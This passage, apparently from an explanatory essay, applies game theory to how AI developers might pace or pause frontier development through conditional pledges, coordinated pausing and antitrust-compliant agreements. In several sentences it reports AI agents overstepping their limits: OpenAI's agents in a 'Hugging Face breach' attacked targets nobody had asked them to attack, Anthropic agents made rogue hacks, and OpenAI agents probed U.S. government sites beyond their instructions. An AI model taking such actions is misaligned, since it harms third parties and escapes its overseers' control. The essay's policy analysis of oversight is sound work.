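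The slogan "I will if you will" comes from a 2015 article on carbon pricing by David MacKay and three co-authors, which Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017) reprint in *Global Carbon Pricing*. In the article's example, ten selfish players have $10 each and pledge money to a common pot, which a referee doubles and shares out equally. If each player must pay exactly what it pledged, every dollar it puts in returns only 20 cents to it, so nobody pledges anything.

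Now suppose the referee makes everyone pay only as much as the lowest pledge. If the others have pledged $10, a player that reduces its own pledge by $1 reduces everyone's payment by $1, so it saves $1 and loses $2. No player can lose by pledging the full $10, so all of them do, and each ends with $20.

The referee enforces pledges in both versions, so enforcement alone doesn't produce cooperation. MacKay and co-authors compare individual pledges to a road on which drivers choose their own speed limits, where the police would have nothing useful to enforce. A common rule of the kind in Gan's model works like an ordinary speed limit. Each developer accepts a lower speed because the limit also binds the others.

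The rule's weakness is that the least willing player decides for everyone. If one of the ten gained nothing from the pot, it would pledge nothing, and the other nine would pay nothing either. Likewise, one developer in a deadlock could keep all five at full speed, unless the other four excluded it and accepted that it would keep racing.

The rule also needs a single number to base pledges on. MacKay and co-authors propose a carbon price because percentage cuts had already failed as a common measure. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, considered at least ten formulas for sharing out cuts and agreed on none, and the final national figures ranged from an 8% cut to a 10% increase. Developers might have the same trouble with percentage cuts in compute, because a leader and a follower would give up different things.

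### Making five developers pivotal

Treaties put conditional promises into practice through minimum-participation clauses, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011). A convention on pollution in the north-east Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties to join.

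Without a conditional clause, only three of the five developers stayed in the coalition. A member of the full coalition got 1.0 but could get 1.6 by leaving, because the other four would continue the slowdown. Suppose the agreement now binds nobody unless all five join. A developer that stays out gets 0, because its absence cancels the slowdown, so joining is worth 1.0 to each member. The clause has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which is how *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (Spiller and Bolle, 2017) classifies any such game in which success requires everyone.

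The developers would choose this clause themselves if they cared only about their own payoffs. In the model by McEvoy and colleagues, players vote on the minimum membership before they know who will join. If exactly k of the five developers join and each is equally likely to be among them, a developer's expected payoff is 0.2k. That is 0.6 with a minimum of three, 0.8 with four and 1.0 with five, so all of them should vote for five. However, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice find in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that countries can agree on a minimum that leaves some of them outside.

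The clause can also solve the earlier problem with weak penalties, where two outsiders would both gain by joining together but neither would join alone. If their membership takes effect only when both have signed, neither risks anything by signing first.

A high minimum has a price, because a single refusal blocks the agreement. The table assumes that each developer decides independently.

| Members required | Total gain if exactly that many join | Chance of success if each joins with 90% probability | Chance of success if each joins with 70% probability |
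| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 99% | 84% |
| 4 | 4 | 92% | 53% |
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 17% |

If one developer would never join, the highest minimum that can work is four. But each of the four would get 0.6 while the outsider got 1.6, and people tend to resent such arrangements. When McEvoy and colleagues ran the game in a laboratory, coalitions usually formed if the best outcome required everybody. If it required only half the group, a coalition of that size formed in 23% of trials. In another 18%, everyone joined, though the extra members paid without adding anything. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) similarly reports that players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions that left room for free riders.

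McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of inequality. Suppose each developer subtracts from its payoff some multiple of the average amount by which the other four do better. In a coalition of three, two of the other four do better by 1, so the average gap is 0.5, and a multiple above 0.4 more than cancels a member's gain of 0.2. In a coalition of four, only one does better by 1, so the average gap is 0.25, and the multiple would have to exceed 2.4 to outweigh a member's gain of 0.6. A mild dislike of inequality could therefore break up a coalition of three but not a coalition of four.

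Most such clauses determine only when a treaty takes effect. To keep all five developers pivotal, the agreement would also have to end if any one of them left. As before, that threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the remaining four too. A member gains by leaving if it thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that the others will carry on. A contract that ended automatically would be more convincing than a declared intention to end the agreement, but the four could still sign a new contract the next day.

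### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests from late 1958 to 1961 without a treaty. Their pledges show how conditions can fail and how countries can continue to show restraint without fully agreeing on those conditions.

The Soviet government made the first offer in the spring of 1958. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that the Soviet Union had just finished an intense series of tests and now promised to stop, while reserving the right to test again if the United States did. An American series was about to begin, so Eisenhower saw the promise as easy to make and its condition as almost certain to fail. The American tests went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed its own that autumn.

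In August, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States would then extend the suspension year by year if an inspection system was working. Britain made a similar offer. The State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement* had set a calendar date, 1 October, and made American restraint conditional on both the Soviet Union and Britain. The final offer still had a short list of participants, a clear starting point and a simple test of compliance, which was whether a country had exploded a bomb.

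The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. A week later, *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) announced that the Soviet Union had continued testing after that date. This broke the American condition for suspending tests, but the United States still did not resume testing, and the Soviet Union then stopped too. A strict trigger strategy would have ended the moratorium in its first week.

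France was developing its own bomb and had made no pledge. It exploded its first device in the Sahara in February 1960 and tested again over the following year. Soviet officials protested that a Western ally was testing while they held back. Even so, the three original powers refrained from testing for another year and a half, although Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume. Testing by one outsider, well behind the leaders, did not immediately end their restraint, but it gave them an excuse to abandon it.

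On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. The series that followed included the largest bomb ever detonated. Tests on that scale take months to prepare, and the pledges had not covered preparation. The United States resumed testing underground within about two weeks.

The moratorium lasted almost three years, longer than many proposed AI slowdowns. But a developer can train a model in private, whereas most nuclear explosions are easy to detect. The negotiators did argue over small underground ones. The three governments also had weapons that deterred attack, so a rival's new tests did not threaten them with immediate defeat, and they had no customers to lose by waiting.

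*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses a proposed pause between the United States and China, argues that reciprocal restraint works only if each side can respond in time when the other secretly advances. It finds that there is less time to respond when the rival is equally capable. The United States still had time to respond after the first Soviet nuclear explosion, but a developer that discovered a rival's secret progress only when a new model appeared might already have lost the contest.

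### Europe's offer to cut emissions by 30%

In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The offer stayed open through the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, but the Union never adopted the 30% target.

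The offer set a target year and a clear figure for Europe's own cut, but it didn't list exactly which countries had to act or give a formula for "comparable". No other government could tell what it would have to do to trigger the extra cut. Several other governments also made conditional offers. Australia promised a small cut regardless and larger ones if the world reached a sufficiently ambitious agreement. All these governments could keep their promises without any of them making its larger cut. Heitzig and colleagues find the same weakness in the national pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement, where the few conditions are mostly too vague or too hard to compare to have much effect.

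Better wording might not have been enough, because the extra ten percentage points amounted to only about 1% of the world's emissions, a small reward for a country considering an expensive cut. Other countries would benefit from Europe's first 20% whatever they did. A conditional offer changes a rival's choice only if the rival values the conditional part more than what it gives up to meet the condition.

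Europe's emissions had fallen by about 30% by 2020, helped by the pandemic. The larger cut was therefore less costly than its opponents had feared, or at least happened partly for other reasons. The condition had neither persuaded other countries nor prevented the reduction.

A frontier developer's offer could influence its rivals more than Europe's offer influenced other countries. With only about five developers, one company's slowdown changes both the danger and the competition for each of the others, while one country's extra emissions cut makes little difference to any other country. But a developer that unconditionally gave up a fifth of its speed might risk permanently losing its place to a rival, a risk the European Union could avoid when cutting its emissions by 20%. AI progress is also harder to measure than emissions, so if governments could not agree on which emissions cuts were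 comparable, developers are likely to find it harder to agree on which slowdowns are.

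## What AI developers have pledged, and what followed

Since 2018, AI developers have promised to slow down, stop or help a rival under various conditions. The table compares the main promises.

| Pledge | Trigger | Whose conduct counts | Who checks | Cost to the company | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | a careful rival nears AGI first | that rival's | OpenAI | its place in the contest | OpenAI never invoked it |
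| Anthropic's scaling policy (2023) | capabilities outrun safeguards | Anthropic's | Anthropic | a pause of any length | no announced pause; weakened in 2026 |
| Anthropic's scaling policy (2026) | Anthropic leads and the risk is serious | rivals', through the size of the lead | Anthropic | up to the whole lead | a six-week delay that fits the terms |
| Anthropic's June statement (2026) | others verifiably slow down | every developer near the frontier | a system that does not exist yet | nothing until triggered | never triggered |
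| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | none | the company's own | outside evaluators | staff time and some secrecy | OpenAI matched it |
| White House accord (September 2026) | none | each signatory's own | auditors, with no rule on who picks them | audits and reports | six companies signed |
| Anthropic's training delay (November 2026) | none | Anthropic's | Anthropic | at least six weeks | no announced match by 5 December |

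### Stopping to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

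No later pledge goes as far. One qualifying rival is enough to trigger it, so it doesn't depend on everyone agreeing. It also removes what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because a company ready to help the winner has little reason to cut corners to beat it.

But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and how close it is to AGI, and it has never invoked the clause. In November 2026 Anthropic, which also presents itself as a safety-minded company, had the best public model on two indexes. Leading an index doesn't show that a company has even odds of building AGI within two years, so OpenAI has not clearly broken its word, though outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

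### Conditions about competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the safeguards each level required. The company pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put those safeguards in place, regardless of what its rivals did. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

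A pause could have set Anthropic back considerably, since it would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic never announced a pause under this policy. In May 2025 it applied the third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and continued development.

By then, developers had begun to add conditions about their competitors. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. The same reasoning applies in the simple stag hunt, where A's restraint no longer prevents the catastrophe once B races.

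OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements will not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

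These clauses amount to "we will relax if others do", the reverse of the usual conditional pledge. As with a trigger strategy, the prospect of a general decline in safeguards might deter a developer from dropping its own first. The clauses could also spread weak safeguards, since one developer that has them gives all the others a reason to weaken theirs.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Time reported that the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told the magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

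In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a leader can gain by waiting for a follower if the follower then paces as well. Anthropic's condition doesn't require the follower to do so. It limits any delay to the length of the lead, which is a few months at most, and a company in second place wouldn't have to delay at all. If every developer adopted the same rule, only the leader would slow down, and it could stop doing so once a rival caught up.

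In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now promises only to make good arguments for its decisions, and judges those arguments itself. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks the new version preserves the goals of the old one. Mowshowitz replies that a company can always convince itself that its argument is good if a release matters enough to it. That criticism also applies to the 2023 policy, under which Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results, but that policy at least had a threshold that others could hold Anthropic to.

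### "If everyone else does"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He answered, "I think so." In a joint appearance with Amodei, Hassabis also said that a slightly slower pace would be better for society but would take coordination.

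Amodei also wished for more time, but blamed the lack of it on geopolitical rivals building the same technology. Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling those rivals advanced chips, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could work out the pace between themselves. In an essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was more pessimistic and called even a substantial slowdown untenable.

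Both answers amount to R > P, and neither shows whether T is larger than R.

Campaigners had been trying to turn such remarks into promises. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to do the same. In March 2026 protesters in San Francisco marched to the offices of several developers to demand a conditional pause.

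One strength of the demand is that a company would lose nothing by making the promise if the others refused. A refusal would therefore suggest that the company was in a deadlock, or that it expected the promise to bind it more tightly than its rivals. Agreeing would reveal less than refusing, because a public statement is not enforceable.

On 4 June Anthropic published its own conditional pledge in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they acknowledge that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They conclude from this and other evidence that AI systems able to build their own successors could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

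Favaro and Clark think the world would benefit from having the option of a slowdown. If systems existed to verify one, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. They add that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It would also need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

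This pledge covers many details that earlier offers ignored, but mostly by listing what is missing. Its wording, "we expect", is weaker than "we will". The condition includes developers in other countries, so one refusal abroad would release Anthropic. Every frontier developer could make the same pledge and keep it while racing at full speed, since nobody has built the verification systems it depends on. Favaro and Clark promise research to help build them.

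Favaro and Clark also explain why Anthropic would not stop first. A lone pause is possible immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation they want. Gan's model gives this some support, since in it one of three developers slowing alone achieves about a quarter of what a common limit would. But a quarter of a large reduction in risk would still be worth having for the public, and Favaro and Clark do not weigh that benefit.

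Some readers doubted the premise or the remedy. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that critics were not convinced. A Council on Foreign Relations article called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control and argued that the race cannot slow down. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

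### One essay and three endorsements

By September Amodei had become convinced that the industry had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

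In the essay, Amodei also argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made that difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed immediately and without conditions to giving evaluators this access, but made no such commitment on the speed of development.

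Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals replied within nine hours. Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was correct.

The replies differed more than the headlines suggested. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would delay releases but not research. Hassabis endorsed a direction but made no commitment. Altman pledged that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and said it did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to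 the Associated Press.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that a refusal would show the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture (rules written to suit the companies they govern) or an election-season trick. But refusing to go first doesn't prove bad faith, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still be unwilling to slow down alone.

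Anthropic and OpenAI have only partly kept the promise on evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but says that neither company is giving full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Full access to safety information would also show an outsider much of what a rival would like to know.

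### An accord with no speed limit

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). They represented all five American frontier developers, as well as Nvidia.

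They agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any attempt to hack into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

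The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The one-page text contains no penalties, no limit on speed and no rule about who chooses the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Barrett's work on treaties would predict this combination of full membership and light duties, since no signatory gains much by leaving an accord that requires little. The accord may still help a later slowdown. Regular meetings give the developers somewhere to discuss standards, and auditors who already know a company's systems could check a limit on development speed more easily than new auditors. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so a clean report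 may not mean the same thing for every company.

### The pauses that did happen

No conditional pledge has yet led a developer to slow down. All the interruptions developers have disclosed were unilateral and came from two companies.

In the summer OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. The companies did not present these pauses as a joint effort. On 18 August OpenAI announced a pause in some model work, partly because its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need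 to slow down. Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks later.

In late September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models, after agents it had sent to search federal websites went beyond their instructions. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), and it expected to have to pause again.

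Anthropic's November delay is different because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would move pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It had also postponed the general release of some advanced models, while smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

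Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and as part of its plan it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These transfers are harder to dismiss than a change of date, because those people are no longer making models more capable.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help to build its successor. Other research can continue with the previous model during those two weeks, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over the previous one.

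These measures have not yet had a visible effect on the pace of public releases. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model ten days after the September essay, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 162.5, for a model Anthropic released in June, to 174, for one it released in November. The trend since 2024 would have produced a rise of about six points over those five months, rather than 11.5. Each score has a margin of error of several points, but there is no sign of a slowdown. METR's estimate of Anthropic's internal progress also suggests no slowdown.

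This evidence cannot show whether the pauses worked. Models released in the autumn came mostly from earlier training, and if a model starts training in January instead of November, the delay will not affect releases until 2027. Progress might also have been faster without the pauses. So far, two developers have interrupted their work for a few weeks at a time, and the frontier has kept advancing at least as fast as before.

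Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit organisation on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Game theory gives a reason to agree, since a pause disclosed only afterwards cannot trigger other companies' conditional pledges, and rivals have no date to plan around when a pause lasts until the company feels confident.

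### Why OpenAI matched the evaluators but not the delay

Within days of Anthropic's offer, OpenAI promised to admit evaluators. This is largely because admitting them doesn't delay the next model, whereas a slowdown would, though evaluators do take up staff time and learn some secrets.

A delay does set a developer back, and Gan's contest formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose three equally matched developers compete for the prize, and delaying training by six weeks makes a developer arrive six weeks later. The table shows what each developer would lose by delaying, depending on how many others have already delayed.

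| Rivals that have already delayed | Chance of the prize without a delay | Chance with a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 31.1% |
| One | 34.5% | 32.2% |
| Both | 35.7% | 33.3% |

A developer that delays loses about 2.3 percentage points in every row, whether it goes first or follows a rival. If all three delay, each returns to 33.3%, and all are safer. A developer also gains some safety from its own delay, but in Gan's baseline a month must be worth about 8% to offset the loss. The figures depend on Gan's assumption about how strongly the market rewards early arrival, but the pattern does not depend on the exact value.

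Reputation has the opposite effect on the use of evaluators. Amodei tells people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. This is part of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", which can spread any practice whose benefits for recruitment and public trust outweigh its drawbacks. Using evaluators seems to meet that test, but a long slowdown probably does not, because the best recruits and customers also want the best model.

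Anthropic's delay goes ahead whatever other companies do, so a rival loses nothing by ignoring the offer. Anthropic could instead have promised six weeks immediately and six more if OpenAI and Google each delayed by the same amount. Each rival would then have had something to gain by agreeing, and a refusal would have been more informative. Companies might break competition law by discussing such terms in private, but Anthropic could at least have set them out in a public offer.

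Another explanation is that rivals have had little time to respond. Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned a postponement in October, but Amodei's essay presenting it as a step towards pacing was only five days old on 5 December. OpenAI can also fairly say that it paused first, in September. Its own account suggests that the two rivals have not been taking turns, though the sequence of pauses since the summer could look that way. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and it gives the September pause as an example of a decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

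OpenAI made that complaint in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, and a rule that developers must show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they ask every other frontier developer to make the same commitment, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

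The proposal tries to supply a common test of compliance, which most conditional pledges lack. OpenAI favours thresholds based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models.

Perplexity is a seriously flawed measure for comparing rival developers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculates them with internal code. InfoCom adds that OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman's pledge never to build superintelligence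 unsafely also has a weakness, since each developer would decide for itself whether it was surrendering control.

### Marketing, or not enough

Some critics of AI developers think the developers exaggerate the danger for profit, while others think the developers take it too lightly.

The suspicion of marketing is understandable. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found readings of the September essay ranging from a ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale to a proposal that was far too weak. After the November essay, some people accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus in October, saying it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights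 (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

That disclosure weakens the claim that the delay was a new sacrifice, but it also counts against the idea that Anthropic invented a noble motive afterward. The prospectus gave a security reason weeks before the essay appeared, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. Outsiders still can't easily tell a deliberate delay from a late project, which limits how much a rival can learn from it. Embedded evaluators could help if they were free to report what they saw.

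Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company is poor evidence of why the shares rose, but it gives no sign that a six-week delay frightens shareholders. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale beyond 2026 and gave safety work as the reason, which also fits badly with the marketing theory.

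Anthropic's defenders can also cite its decision to hold back the first version of Claude. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed it for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that he thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, and the race began without Anthropic. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept commercial losses for the sake of caution, and that one company's caution may not slow the others.

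On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics issued a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the statement. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

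The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The complaint about the broken promise is stronger, because a developer that withdraws a demanding commitment when it is nearly due gives its rivals a reason to doubt its next one, and a conditional pledge is unlikely to work if rivals don't trust it.

Responding to the complaint that Anthropic kept releasing models, Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Amodei rejects the idea of a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says Anthropic aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to press competitors to copy them. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

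Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that, or why it would then stop. A more basic objection is to Amodei's description of a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is undesirable only because authoritarian states would continue, Amodei should welcome one that included them. If it would be undesirable even then, verification would not bring Anthropic into a pause, although a milder slowdown might still suit it. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say which it is. In game theory terms, Anthropic may face a coordination problem over a pause or be in a deadlock, and its rivals need to know which before they can judge what its conditional pledge is worth.

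## What could make a joint slowdown binding

A promise doesn't change the payoffs, so a developer that would have gained by racing still would. A binding agreement has to change the payoffs, or at least how long a defector benefits from them. In the first two-developer game, a developer got 6 for racing alone (T), 5 for joint restraint (R), 1 for a joint race (P) and 0 for restraint alone (S).

A penalty that cuts T below 5 makes joint restraint stable. If the penalty applies only to a developer that races alone, a joint race stays stable too, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Compensation that lifts S above 1 gives a developer a reason to hold back when its rival races. Compensation alone is not enough, because with T still at 6, each developer would race if it expected the other to hold back. Faster detection changes neither payoff, but it shortens how long a defector earns T.

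### Pausing when a test fails

In a 2023 proposal, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggest that a failed safety test at one developer should stop related work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
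3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

A developer that found a danger and stopped alone would get S. Under the scheme its rivals stop too, so it gets something closer to R and loses less by admitting a bad result. Each developer also has a reason to share its safety methods, because a rival's failure would interrupt its own work.

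The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Who checks | What a developer risks by not pausing | Who decides when work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | the public and whistleblowers | its reputation | each developer |
| Pausing agreement | the other developers | contractual penalties | the developers together |
| Mutual auditor | one auditor for all | breach of its contract with the auditor | the auditor |
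| Legal requirement | a regulator | fines | the regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider a mutual auditor the most promising option for the near term and think the law should eventually require pausing. They admit that a developer under contract could keep going and pay the penalty. Penalties tied to revenue would make that more expensive. Cloud companies could also write the pause into their terms of service and cut off a defector's computing power.

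Developers could also abuse the trigger by reporting a false alarm, the leader to hold its rivals back and those behind to catch up. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail. They also warn that developers might keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then advance rapidly when it ends.

### When an agreement to pause breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that in a joint pause, rival companies would agree to stop developing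 and releasing their products. If judges treated that as a plain restriction of output, the companies' motives would not be a defense.

The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. If each decides alone to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract among them carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product, so a court might treat the arrangement as a joint restraint. Felstead notes that the notification, verification and penalties for defection that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement exists.

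Developers might win if a court applied the rule of reason, but safety is a difficult defence even under that standard. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a defence based on catastrophic risks to people outside the industry. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

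In the five-developer example, each company gained 1.0 more from slowing down together than from a joint race. If each expected legal costs above 1.0, none would sign. European Union competition law also makes agreements that restrict competition void, so a court there would not enforce the penalties in such an agreement. Amodei has asked for an American waiver, but according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

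The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Joint research is much safer legally, but it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

### Who needs an exemption

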